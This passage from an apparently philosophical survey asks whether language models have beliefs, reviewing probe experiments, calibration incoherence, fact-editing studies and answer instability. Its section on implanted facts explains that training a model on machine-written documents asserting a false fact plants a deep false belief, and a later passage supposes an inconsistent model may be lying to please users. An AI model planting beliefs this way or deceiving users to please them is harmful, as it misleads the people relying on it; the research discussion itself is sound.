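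Leitgeb's penguin network satisfies coherence because of its mapping rules. It is also uniform, since the same check applies to every formula. It has no output, so we can't test it for use. In a language model, coherence and uniformity are empirical questions.

### The 2026 test of all four conditions

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes and controls. They applied the probes to the residual stream and to individual attention heads in several models that predict text one token at a time.

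Large models met the accuracy condition well. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard pushed the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, which reliably changed the models' behaviour. They found only moderate coherence, which they measured by calibrating the probes' outputs as probabilities and by applying probes trained on one dataset to another. To test uniformity, they trained a probe on varied data and found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects.

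The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, which explains the title. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. (Functionalists define a belief by the role it plays.)

This is the best evidence so far that one kind of state can do reasonably well on all four conditions. The finding about uniformity is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it depends on varied training data. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity so that a probe could reveal what a model believes about subjects nobody has labels for, and the training data can't include those subjects. Steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, but a belief has to affect behaviour in the right way. Steering that made a model generally less competent would also change its behaviour.

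Coherence seems to be the main weakness, and there is other evidence of this. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, examines common ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers. Researchers usually check whether the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. But calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. If 70% of the statements in a test are true, an estimator that gives every statement a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, even though the probabilities it would give a statement and its negation add up to 1.4.

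Matta and colleagues found that models had lower confidence on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration didn't reduce these inconsistencies. Matta and colleagues conclude that current confidence estimates are not coherent probabilities. Their results don't rule out a more coherent state inside the model, because the estimates may measure that state poorly. People often report incoherent probabilities too, and we still ascribe beliefs to them.

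### Implanted facts

Researchers can also study a model's beliefs by giving it a new one. In the best-known experiment, which Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues (2022) found activity in a middle layer that was crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They adjusted that layer so the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than a single sentence.

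But the change was fragile. When researchers gave such a model the beginning "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily complete that sentence. Edits of this kind also seem to depend on particular words, as the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

More recent tests measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact, in three ways:

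- whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates that depend on it only through several steps
- whether it keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or tells it to check its own answer
- whether linear probes find that the model represents the fact in the same way as things it already knew

Training the model on many documents, written by a language model, in which the false fact is true often produced deep belief by these standards. Prompting the model with the fact or editing a few of its weights did not.

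The first test is close to Stich's requirement that beliefs be inferentially promiscuous. A model that believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome should be able to estimate how long it takes to walk there from the Colosseum, even if no edit or document mentioned that walk. Comparing implanted facts with existing knowledge is also useful because it doesn't require a definition of belief. If an implanted fact and an ordinary one have the same effects and the same kind of representation, we should use the same term for the model's attitude to both.

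Training, which can adjust weights throughout the model, worked, but changing a small part of the model produced a shallow imitation of a belief. This difference is relevant to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that networks don't store beliefs separately.

### Representations without stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: that a state carry information, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five, counting training as selection.

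Their evidence on structure comes from Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired names for shades of red with their RGB values. The model could then predict the RGB values for shades of blue, although it had been trained only on text. It must already have had some representation of how the colours are related.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe evidence that complicates this. Later work on Othello-GPT suggests that it uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general ones, to get from the board to its next move. Some models that learned "A is B" failed to answer questions that required "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are complex and depend heavily on context.

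Having beliefs requires more than this, because beliefs are also supposed to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters much that language models mostly produce text, since people accomplish a great deal by text alone. Systems that use a language model to write software can break a task into steps, test their work and change their plan when a test fails. It is natural to describe such a system as wanting to complete the task and having beliefs about the code.

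There are reasons for caution even here. The user sets the system's goal, and many systems start each session with no memory of earlier ones. A system's behaviour also depends on its original training, later fine-tuning and current instructions, which may conflict. The lack of memory is the weakest reason, since developers can give a system memory, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs.

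Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer from yes to no, which makes it hard to ascribe a belief to the model. They suggest two replies.

One explanation is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. A session about chess contains an agent that wants to win at chess, and a session about poetry contains a different one. This explains why a model differs between sessions, but not why it contradicts itself within a single conversation. It also fits badly with implanted facts, which affect all later sessions because they are stored in the weights.

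The other reply is that the model's beliefs are stable and only its answers vary, perhaps because it always aims to please the user. On this view, an inconsistent model may be lying. Feng and colleagues' experiments provide a small example. Instructing the model to answer the opposite changed its answers but hardly affected the propositions they decoded, although those propositions were only about a short passage. To support the reply more generally, researchers would need to show that the output of truth probes stays the same when rewording a question changes the model's answer. The moderate results for coherence suggest that this will be true only some of the time.

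Wilder, in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?*, thinks that ascribing beliefs to a system is worthwhile when it behaves coherently enough for us to predict what it will do. By that standard, a model whose answers varied unpredictably would have few beliefs, however consistent its activations were.

Chalmers's response to unreliability lets us decide whether a model has a belief one question at a time. If a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, it plausibly has a belief, which is true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong. If its answer depends on the wording, it seems to make different judgements on different occasions. So a model could believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no settled belief about whether most people benefit from taking vitamins.
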